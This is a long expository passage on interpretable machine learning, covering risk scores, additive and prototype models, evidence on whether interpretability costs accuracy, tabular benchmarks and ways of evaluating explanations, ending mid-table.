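| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
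|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 30 with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, scores 1 point, so his risk is 50.0%. If he were 22, he would score 2 points and his risk would be 73.1%. With six prior arrests instead of three, the 22-year-old would meet the first two conditions, score 3 points and have a risk of 88.1%.

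The percentages come from the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here the program applies it to the score minus one:

*risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))*

With 1 point, the exponent is zero and the risk is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50.0%. With 2 points, it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73.1%. The program learns the constant "minus one" along with the points.

Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by *e*, about 2.7, so the increase in risk depends on the starting score. Going from 1 point to 2 adds about 23 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 adds only about 7. Someone who reads the points without the table could easily miss this.

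A common shortcut is to train a logistic regression and round its weights. Ustun and Rudin tried this on the same records, with a limit of five items. Simple rounding turned most weights into zeros and left only one item. Enlarging the weights before rounding kept five items, but the predicted risks differed from the real rates by 24.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM.

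RiskSLIM avoids rounding by searching only among whole numbers. It replaces the loss with a simpler function that never exceeds it, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution to make the simpler function more accurate. Repeating these steps gives a lower limit on the true minimum. For the arrest records, its best model was still 3.9% above that limit after the allowed 20 minutes, so any better model that may exist would be only slightly better by this measure.

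Developers can add other requirements to the search. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score that predicts seizures in intensive care patients. They had 5,427 brain recordings with 87 possible inputs. The doctors wanted a model they could check quickly, so the first version used at most six inputs. The search also excluded any model in which a known risk factor, such as an earlier seizure, lowered the predicted risk.

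*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a scoring system for prisoners in which adverse indicators must raise the predicted risk and a good response to rehabilitation must lower it, as prison staff would expect. A similar constraint would have kept the asthma rule out of a pneumonia score, though it would not have shown how asthmatic patients fare at home.

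These constraints make a model easier to accept, but they also prevent it from contradicting the experts. If a rehabilitation programme made prisoners more likely to reoffend, a model constrained to lower the risk score for progress in the programme could not show it. Developers who impose a constraint should therefore train a version without it and look at where the two differ.

Another worry is that a short score may depend on which records happen to be in the training data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) trained RiskSLIM on five overlapping parts of a large dataset from Kentucky. For each of two outcomes, a drug offence or a violent offence within two years, all five runs produced the same model. This is reassuring about Kentucky, but any two parts shared most of their records, so it is little evidence that another state would get the same score.

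### Additive models

A scoring system treats people aged 39 and 40 differently even though they are almost the same age. An additive model can avoid such jumps by using a curve for each input:

*log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(creatinine) + …*

The log-odds are the number that goes into the logistic function, like "score minus one" in the arrest example. Each *f* is a curve that shows how much one input adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. A common training method starts with flat curves and goes through the inputs in turn many times, adjusting each input's curve slightly to reduce the remaining errors. Some versions of the model also allow a few pairs of inputs to have a joint effect, which developers can plot as a coloured grid.

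The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the old pneumonia data was of this kind. Doctors can find and correct suspect patterns in such a model. Suppose, for example, that the creatinine curve rises as kidney function gets worse, then drops sharply above a certain level. A doctor might suspect that hospitals start dialysis at about that level, so the patients look safer than they would be without it.

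For one such patient, the constant is −3.0, age adds 0.8 and creatinine subtracts 0.5. If the other inputs add nothing, the total is −2.7 and the predicted risk is 6.3%. The doctor could redraw the end of the curve so that high creatinine adds 1.2 instead. The total would then be −1.0 and the risk 26.9%. Predictions for patients with lower creatinine would not change. An ordinary neural network has no single curve that the doctor could redraw.

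The doctor still has to decide where the new curve should go. The records do not show what would have happened without dialysis, so the 1.2 is an expert's guess. Other curves may also contain part of the same pattern. If the data included a column for admission to a kidney ward, for instance, the curve for that column might be too low as well.

Removing creatinine and retraining could make this worse. The program might reproduce the same pattern from related columns, where the doctor would be less likely to notice it. It is therefore often safer to keep a suspect input during training and correct its curve afterwards.

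Sokol and Vogt point out that additive models can, with some caveats, remain interpretable at any size, because people can examine each part separately. Rudin puts more emphasis on seeing how all the inputs work together. She favours short models for structured data because people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two.

An additive pneumonia model with 46 curves would meet Sokol and Vogt's standard but not Rudin's. It would suit a team that has a week to look for strange patterns. A doctor with five minutes could see which curves contributed most to a patient's score, but would probably not check the whole model.

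### Prototype networks

Curves and points are of little use for a photograph. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, therefore designed a neural network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a bird in four steps:

1. Ordinary neural network layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers.
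2. The network compares every cell with its stored prototypes, which are similar lists taken from training photographs. One might represent the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity score is:

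*similarity = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]*

Here *d* is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the lists are nearly identical and approaches zero as *d* grows.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With only these two prototypes and those weights, the totals would be:

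*clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23*

*Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53*

The real network has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all.

Training has three stages. In the first, the program adjusts the image layers and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. These adjustments are meant to reduce wrong answers, bring part of each photograph close to a prototype of the right species, and keep photographs away from prototypes of other species. In the second stage, the program replaces each prototype with the closest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so people can look at the patch it came from. In the third, it adjusts only the final weights.

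Grote discusses a medical version that Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues built in 2021 to judge whether breast lesions on mammograms are malignant. Their network compares a lesion's edge with stored examples. ProtoPNet was trained with only species names as labels, but Barnett's team also had radiologists mark the relevant areas on some images. Training penalised the network for relying on anything else. A radiologist can see which area the network used and which earlier cases it resembled, whereas a saliency map would show only the area.

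Grote finds this closer to clinical reasoning than saliency maps are. But he notes that nobody had shown whether it reduced diagnostic errors or gave developers better control of the model. He also doubts that the method would work as well where doctors do not yet know what to look for.

### When the matches make no sense to people

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the model's last step is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on whether the network's measure of similarity resembles human judgment.

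Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a prototype network can treat parts of images as similar when people see no resemblance. They made changes to bird photographs that people would hardly notice, and the network then matched prototypes to parts of the bird that looked nothing like them. Deliberate tampering may be rare in a hospital, but JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files, also distorted the matches. Two hospitals that save their scans differently could therefore get different matches for the same tumour.

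The highlighted area can also mislead. Each cell in the grid contains information from the pixels around it, because the earlier layers combine neighbouring parts of the image. The network may highlight a bird's head when the match depends partly on the branch behind it.

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) showed nearly 1,000 participants image classifiers' predictions with explanations, either from prototype networks or from two other methods, and asked them to judge which predictions were correct. Participants tended to trust explained predictions even when they were wrong, and had trouble distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones. Their judgements of similarity also differed from the prototype networks' similarity scores.

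Most participants were not bird experts, so a radiologist might do better with mammograms. The result still casts serious doubt on the claim that "this looks like that" is a natural way for people to follow a network. Even a faithful explanation does not help someone who cannot see why the network rates two patches as similar. Clear models for structured data do not guarantee understanding either, and in one experiment they made errors harder to spot.

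Researchers have tried several repairs. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds information about why a patch matches, such as whether colour or shape matters most. This helps when a person would otherwise assume the network matched a beak by shape when it actually used colour. However, this added information is a post-hoc explanation of an inherently interpretable model, so users again have to ask whether the explanation is faithful.

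*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) lets people inspect a network's prototypes and mark which ones it should keep or forget, and then trains the network further. A radiologist could reject a prototype that shows a metal marker instead of lung tissue. This would remove an obvious shortcut, but the remaining prototypes might still match new images in ways that make no sense to the radiologist.

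BagNet, one of the other methods in *HIVE*, avoids the problem of surrounding pixels by scoring many small patches of an image separately and adding up the scores. A map of the important patches is therefore faithful to the calculation, but how the model scores each patch is still hard to follow.

Grote therefore places BagNet, like the mammography network, in his "moderate" category rather than the "strong" one. He doubts that a simple model could replace a very accurate network for difficult medical images, and he thinks the moderate kind is more practical for clinics.

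### The work involved

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take much more effort to build. Constraints usually make the search for a model harder, as in CORELS and RiskSLIM, while most post-hoc methods use easier calculations. Developers also need experts to decide what makes a model understandable in their field and to help choose the inputs. Prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. She also says that using a black box is much easier when the data are clean and complete.

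She argues that the effort is worthwhile because the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes setting outweighs the time of analysts and computers. This is convincing for a score that a state will use on thousands of defendants, but less so for a small hospital that has no analysts and must choose from the products on sale. The hospital may not have to do the work itself, though. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a scoring system by hand before RiskSLIM helped, but once such a score exists, its developers can print it on a card and other hospitals can test it on their own patients.

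## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

The belief that complicated models predict better goes back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma" and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, published a chart on which models became harder to explain as they became more accurate. Rudin objects that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

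Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Whether she is right depends on what people mean by a trade-off. They often run together three claims:

- Interpretability always costs accuracy. A single task on which a readable model predicts as well as any black box refutes this.
- Interpretability usually costs accuracy. Only comparisons on many representative tasks can settle this.
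- Interpretability costs accuracy on the task at hand. A hospital or court has to build both kinds of model on its own data to find out.

The best interpretable model cannot fit the training data better than the best model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all models. But a more flexible model may fit chance patterns in the training data and then do worse on new cases.

Rudin rejects the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy, and for structured data with meaningful inputs she also rejects the claim that it usually does. On such data, she writes, logistic regression and rule lists often predict about as well as neural networks or boosted trees (many small decision trees added together, each correcting the errors of those before it). Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, saying that people can "pretty much always" find an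 accurate and interpretable model, even when the task calls for a deep neural network.

### Many good models

Rudin explains why accurate, readable models might be common with an idea called the Rashomon set. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He applied it to datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as:

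*Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }*

Here *F* is a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels, and *L* is the average loss on the training data. The model in *F* with the lowest loss is *f̂*, and *θ* is the extra loss that people will tolerate. If the best model has an error rate of 30% and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model in *F* with an error rate of up to 31%.

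Such sets can be large even for small models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows 1,365 small decision trees that all perform nearly as well as the best possible tree on the Florida COMPAS records.

Rudin's argument has three steps:

1. Data are limited and outcomes are uncertain, so many different models fit about equally well.
2. A large and varied set of good models probably includes some that a simpler model can closely imitate.
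3. A close imitation of a good model is nearly as good, so the set probably contains a simple model.

Semenova and colleagues proved a version of this. They assume that models which behave alike have similar losses, and that every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance *δ*. In the largest possible set of good models that are all more than 2*δ* apart, each model has its own simple neighbour, so there are at least as many simple models that are nearly as good as there are models in the set.

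The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the best complex model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss. If that is true, an accurate simple model exists however small the Rashomon set is, and a larger set only adds more such models. Someone who thinks a task needs a complicated model will deny this assumption.

Semenova and colleagues conjecture that real datasets resemble the ones in their theorems. They tested this on 38 tabular datasets with five training methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees. For each dataset they also estimated the Rashomon ratio, the share of all seven-level decision trees whose error rate was within five percentage points of the best any method achieved. Where the ratio was largest, the five methods scored within about five points of each other. Where it was small, their scores were sometimes similar and sometimes very different.

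The ratios that Semenova and colleagues call "large" were still tiny, around one tree in 10³⁹. Nobody would find a good tree by picking simple ones at random, so the result depends on simple models being much better than random ones. They acknowledge that the ratio can look too small when the class contains many useless models.

Five percentage points is also a generous tolerance for a high-stakes decision, since it allows 50 more errors in every 1,000 cases. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that with a lot of data and a small enough tolerance, the average model in a Rashomon set loses almost as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. A developer who searches the set for a readable model should therefore check how much accuracy that model loses, because membership of the set guarantees only that the loss is no more than *θ*.

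### Noisy outcomes

Later work tries to predict when the Rashomon set will be large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces large sets to noise, or randomness in the outcomes. For example, two defendants with identical records may differ in whether they reoffend. A very flexible model can memorise both outcomes without learning anything useful from them. When its developers see that it does badly on held-back cases, they switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best. This share is called the Rashomon ratio, and the paper confirms on 19 datasets that it is larger for simpler classes.

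Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects simple models to do well on noisy problems, such as predicting crime, loan defaults and many health outcomes. She contrasts these with recognising objects in photographs, which is not noisy because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability partly because his simple models were too simple. They were linear models, in which risk must rise or fall steadily with age, and decision trees that a 1984 program built one question at a time.

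The same theory explains why a simple model can be a good replacement for a black box but a poor explanation of it. Real outcomes are noisy, but a black box always gives the same output for the same input. A short rule list may therefore predict arrests as well as a neural network does without reproducing the network's predictions.

Noise limits how accurate any model can be and makes complicated patterns harder to learn from a few hundred cases, but it does not remove those patterns. With millions of cases, a flexible model can average out much of the noise and may gain accuracy from a pattern that a simple model cannot express. The argument from noise is therefore more convincing for a small hospital's records than for a national database.

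### Arrests, loans and manholes

In her best-known example, Rudin reports that the three-rule list predicts arrest about as accurately as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

This is good evidence that Broward County did not need a secret formula to get that level of accuracy, but weak evidence about complicated models, because Rudin believes COMPAS is a simple formula too.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid came closer to testing complexity in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). On the Broward records, a logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions was right for 66.8% of defendants, against 65.4% for COMPAS. A more flexible, nonlinear model that used seven facts about each defendant was right for 65.2%. Neither COMPAS, whose workings are secret, nor the more complex model was more accurate than the simple regression, though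 all three were wrong about a third of the time.

Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of 1,000 defendants to people online with no expertise in criminal justice. When 20 people voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67.0% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), a reply to this work, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues obtained nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was particularly large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback. The reply weakens the case for replacing risk scores with human judgement, but it does not show that COMPAS is more accurate than a formula with two inputs.

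Lending provides a cleaner comparison. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compare several models on the same 23 facts about borrowers:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
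| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 69.7% | 0.757 |

A decision tree with only seven end points also reached about 72%. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the exact order means little, but the black boxes show no sign of an advantage. Rudin's warning that researchers tend to tune their own models more carefully than the competition applies to this table too. Still, the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to compete at all, and this result alone refutes the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy.

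Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out the main benefit of a readable model. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, so they were able to point out errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. This is her account of one project, not a controlled experiment, but it shows how interpretability can increase accuracy.

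These comparisons all assume that the simple models are easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues measured both accuracy and understanding, using data from two areas of public policy. To measure understanding, they tested whether people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important input. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, but people could understand black boxes with explanations about as well as the interpretable models. These findings count against both the DARPA chart and the assumption that a readable form guarantees understanding.

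### Benchmarks for structured data

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) concludes that explainable boosting machines, a common type of additive model, are competitive with boosted trees. This conclusion rests on a few well-known datasets, which cannot show whether it usually holds, and a broader test is less favourable to explainable boosting machines.

*TabArena* (2025) compares models on 51 datasets, which, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), its creators selected from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world tables. It ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. It also reports what share of a model's error the best method on each dataset would remove, averaged over the datasets. These are the results for single models after tuning:

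| Model | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1450 | 9.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1236 | 15.0% |

A lead of 239 points means CatBoost would beat the additive model on about 80% of datasets. The margins are smaller than that suggests, since the averages imply that the additive model's error was roughly 8% larger than CatBoost's (for example, 0.217 instead of 0.200). Rudin, Zhong and colleagues say that researchers had to collect unusually hard datasets to find differences between methods. This argument is weaker against a benchmark that was meant to use typical datasets.

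An additive model loses the most accuracy when several inputs matter only in combination. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for patients who are old, have weak kidneys and take a second medicine. An additive model cannot fully represent this, even if it includes joint effects for pairs of inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models sacrifice accuracy for interpretability on data dominated by such combinations but remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets.

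Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently the best at predicting quantities, but the researchers found no such predictable order for sorting cases into classes. If a hospital tries one interpretable model and finds it inaccurate, it therefore can't conclude that interpretability is the cause.

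Boosted trees are no longer the strongest competition. Developers now train large neural networks on huge numbers of artificial tables, and these pretrained networks can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. In the *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) results for the same 51 datasets, the pretrained model EXAONE-Tabular leads a tuned CatBoost by 365 Elo points, a win rate of about 89%. The best method on each dataset would now remove 16.3% of CatBoost's error, twice as much as in 2025. *TabAbax* (2026) compares 99 methods, and one pretrained model, Kumo-Tabular, wins 94.6% of its comparisons.

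Additive models already trailed CatBoost in 2025, so they are presumably further behind these new leaders. The new models are also very hard to interpret. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure inside one family but says people still understand very little about how models in that family compute their predictions. Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems now needs stronger evidence than it did when boosted trees were the main rival.

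The model with the best average over 51 datasets can still lose on records like a hospital's own, so a hospital can't choose a model from that average alone. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the pretrained model TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees, on clinical data. XGBoost scored 0.819 against TabPFN-3's 0.792 on the intensive care records known as MIMIC, and 0.792 against 0.759 on a similar collection called eICU. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on small datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer.

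On structured data, additive models commonly lose a little accuracy compared with black-box models, but large losses seem unusual. The claim that there is "usually no significant difference" fairly summarizes the results on arrests and loans, but it is too strong for structured data in general.

### Images and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved image analysis, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. Her main evidence is that prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

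The results for mammograms are mixed. Alina Jade Barnett's team found that their prototype network was no less accurate at classifying the edges of breast lesions than a black box trained on the same data. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Jon Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, took on the harder task of predicting who would develop breast cancer in the next few years. They simplified Mirai, an accurate black box, so that its prediction depended only on differences between the left and right breasts. For cancer within one year, their model had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71.

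Donnelly's model gives radiologists a reason they can check on the image, but it is clearly worse at ranking patients than the more complicated network. This also complicates the argument from noise, because the network was still more accurate even though it is highly uncertain whether a woman will develop cancer in five years. The kind of input seems to matter as well as the noise in the outcome.

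Rudin, Zhong and colleagues prefer interpretable models but would allow a black box if it is always right, if its output needs no reasons (such as an outline of an organ on a scan), or if there is no practical interpretable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledged in July 2026 that the last exception covers a lot of current AI, including language models. This is hard to reconcile with the "pretty much always" of 2019.

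A month later, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs presented a partial answer in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built Steerling-8B, a language model with an extra layer just before its output. The layer represents the text with concepts that people can name, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, and adds up their contributions to each predicted word. Developers can strengthen or suppress a concept and see the output change.

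On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some of the gap may therefore come from less training rather than from interpretability. In separate experiments, the team trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with model size.

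This is the best evidence so far that interpretability need not cause a large loss of accuracy on text, but it concerns a weaker kind of interpretability than a rule list provides. An ordinary neural network still detects which concepts are present, and part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts. A doctor could see that the concept "kidney failure" contributed to an answer, but not how the model detected it.

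### A small loss, counted in people

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 pneumonia patients a year, of whom 500 will suddenly get worse, and it can monitor 1,000 closely. A black box picks 1,000 patients, including 350 of the 500. A readable model picks 1,000, including 340 of the 500. The black box classifies 92.0% of all patients correctly and the readable model 91.8%. With the readable model, this difference of 0.2 percentage points leaves ten more patients to get worse without close monitoring. If monitoring would have saved one in five of them, two more people die each year.

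Now suppose both models have learned a pattern like the one for asthma, an error that can't be detected from the hospital's records. Because of it, the hospital leaves 15 more patients unmonitored each year who then get worse. If doctors find and correct the pattern only in the readable model, that model does better than the black box by five patients a year. If they overlook it in both, the readable model still does worse by ten.

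The choice between two equally accurate models can still matter to defendants. Suppose two models are each wrong about 340 of 1,000 defendants, and 250 of those errors are the same. Each model then makes 90 errors that the other doesn't, so they give different predictions for 180 people, whose liberty may depend on which model the court happened to choose.

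## Three ways to evaluate interpretability

Two models' accuracy can be compared by counting their errors on held-back cases, but no such count exists for interpretability, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. They modelled these on evaluation in the rest of machine learning, where researchers should show that a game-playing program can beat a human, but test a general method on many standard datasets.

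| | Application-grounded | Human-grounded | Functionally-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts, such as doctors | Usually lay people | Nobody |
| What they do | The real task, or part of it | A simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one | A program calculates a score |
| What researchers measure | Success at the task, such as errors found | Choices between explanations, or predictions of the model's output | A formal property, such as the number of rules |
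| Cost | High, because experts are scarce and experiments need careful design | Lower, with more people to recruit from | Lowest |
| When it fits | The researcher has a particular application in mind | The question is about explanations in general | People have already validated the type of model, the method is immature, or an experiment would be unethical |

### A sepsis alarm at each level

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors have to treat it quickly. Suppose a black box reads patients' records and sounds an alarm when it predicts sepsis. A post-hoc method summarises the black box in one rule: it sounds the alarm if a patient has at least two of three signs. These are a temperature above 38°C, a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, and a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute.

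In an application-grounded test, doctors would treat real patients with the help of the alarm, and only some of the doctors would see the rule. The hospital would count how many patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour and how many others got antibiotics they did not need. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shorter version, such as having doctors judge stored records, because more experts will volunteer for it.

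They add an important baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help others do the same task. Suppose doctors make the right decision for 70 of 100 patients with the alarm alone, 76 with the rule, and 84 with a short note from a senior colleague. The rule helps, but less than half as much as the notes. Without that comparison, the hospital might assume that no explanation could add more than six correct decisions.

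In a human-grounded test, lay people could do any of three tasks:

- **Forced choice.** Participants see two explanations of the same alarm, such as the rule and a chart of SHAP values, and pick the better one.
- **Forward simulation.** Participants see the rule and a patient with a temperature of 38.5°C, a heart rate of 85 and a breathing rate of 24. They predict whether the black box will sound the alarm. According to the rule it will, because the temperature and breathing rate are both high.
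- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants learn that the alarm sounded for this patient and say what would have to change to stop it. According to the rule, a temperature of 38°C would be enough, but a lower heart rate would make no difference.

In both simulation tasks, the right answer depends on what the black box does, not on whether the patient has sepsis. Someone who correctly predicts that it will raise a false alarm has understood it. But a participant who applies the rule perfectly will still be wrong wherever the rule describes the black box incorrectly. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is confusing or that it is unfaithful.

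Forced choice does not test faithfulness. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people looked at up to six explanations of how a network recognised an animal and chose up to two. Explanations from a prototype network scored highest, with 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for the other two methods. Some choices closely matched the features people had said they expected, such as a tiger's stripes. People can like an explanation that highlights stripes even if the network did not use them.

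Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out a different weakness of simulation in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. If participants see the explanation of a test case, it may give away the model's output. Their participants therefore studied explanations of some images and then predicted the outputs for new images without explanations. Testing one method on one task this way cost about $50.

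For a functionally-grounded test, a program could compare the rule with the black box on 10,000 stored records. If they agreed on 9,300, the rule would score 93% for faithfulness. The program could also measure simplicity by counting the signs in the rule. Choosing the proxy is difficult because neither number measures whether the rule helps a doctor.

Functionally-grounded tests do more than save the expense of tests with people, however. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that when a saliency map highlights an unexpected part of an image, a person cannot tell whether the network relied on the wrong area or the map misrepresents the network. Tests that compare the map with the network's behaviour might settle this, but asking more people would not.

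### The matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it essential that the three levels of their taxonomy inform each other. They wanted to know which proxies suit which real applications, what a simplified task must keep from the real one, and which properties of an explanation a proxy should capture. The links between levels need their own evidence, and *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns against taking them for granted.

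The large table of real tasks and methods, which they call a matrix, was their plan for finding the links. Researchers would factorise it, which means looking for a few numbers per task and per method that reproduce all the results. The simplest version uses one number for each:

*benefit of a method for a task = task's number × method's number*

An invented example has two tasks, responding to sepsis alarms and removing abusive social media posts. The benefit of an explanation is the number of extra correct decisions people make per 100 cases compared with having no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that tasks like these may have similar needs, because both involve a quick decision about a single case.

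| | Short rule | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarms | 12 | 6 |
| Abusive posts | 8 | ? |

For sepsis alarms, SHAP values help half as much as the rule. Under the one-factor model this ratio is the same for every task, so the missing value for SHAP values on posts is 8 × 6 / 12 = 4. Multiplying each task's number (3 for sepsis, 2 for posts) by each explanation's number (4 for the rule, 2 for SHAP values) reproduces the whole matrix.

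Suppose moderators try SHAP values and the benefit is 10. The one-factor model is then wrong, perhaps because SHAP values, unlike a short rule, can point to the offending words in a post. Researchers could add a second factor for how well a method handles text. But a two-factor model can fit any value in the fourth cell, so it cannot predict that cell from the other three.

A larger matrix would solve this problem but require more results. A matrix of 20 tasks and 10 methods has 200 cells. A one-factor model needs results for at least 29 of them and a two-factor model for at least 56, and both need more in practice because every result contains some error. The plan therefore saves much work only if a few factors explain most of the differences.

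Doshi-Velez and Kim listed factors that they expected to matter. Several concern the cognitive chunks that make up an explanation.

| Factor | How it might apply to the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| **Tasks** | |
| Global or local | A doctor needs the reason for one alarm, while a safety committee needs the general pattern |
| Area and severity of incompleteness | The hospital may have a full list of dangerous cases to check, or only a general wish for safety |
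| Time available | A doctor has a minute, while the committee has days |
| User's expertise | A specialist may want more detail than a new nurse |
| **Methods** | |
| Form of the chunks | Raw readings, broader concepts such as "signs of infection", or similar past patients |
| Number of chunks | Three signs or 30 |
| Structure of the chunks | Whether the explanation defines "signs of infection" once and then builds on it |
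| Monotonicity and other interactions | Whether risk only rises with temperature, or also rises when temperature is very low |
| Uncertainty | Whether users understand a 70% chance of sepsis |

They proposed testing these guesses with cheap human-grounded experiments before anyone built the matrix. Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested some of the method factors this way in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Participants worked with sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change to the alien's situation would alter it. The team recruited 900 people and analysed the results of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

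Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about one second. Repeating the same conditions had no clear effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the explanation named a concept and reused it than when the rules spelled the concept out, although the researchers had expected them to be faster. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy.

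The patterns were much the same for meals and medicines and for all three kinds of question, which supports the hope that a few factors apply widely. But every explanation was a set of rules, and using invented aliens removed the differences in expertise between real tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to write rules than about whether doctors and moderators need similar explanations.

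### Attempts to fill the matrix

Nobody appears to have built the matrix with experts doing real tasks. The closest attempt is the human-grounded experiment by Colin and colleagues, who tested six methods on three tasks with 1,150 people. They divided participants' accuracy at predicting the network's output after seeing explanations by the accuracy of people who had seen none, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped. These are the results for four of the methods:

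| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Photographs the network often got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
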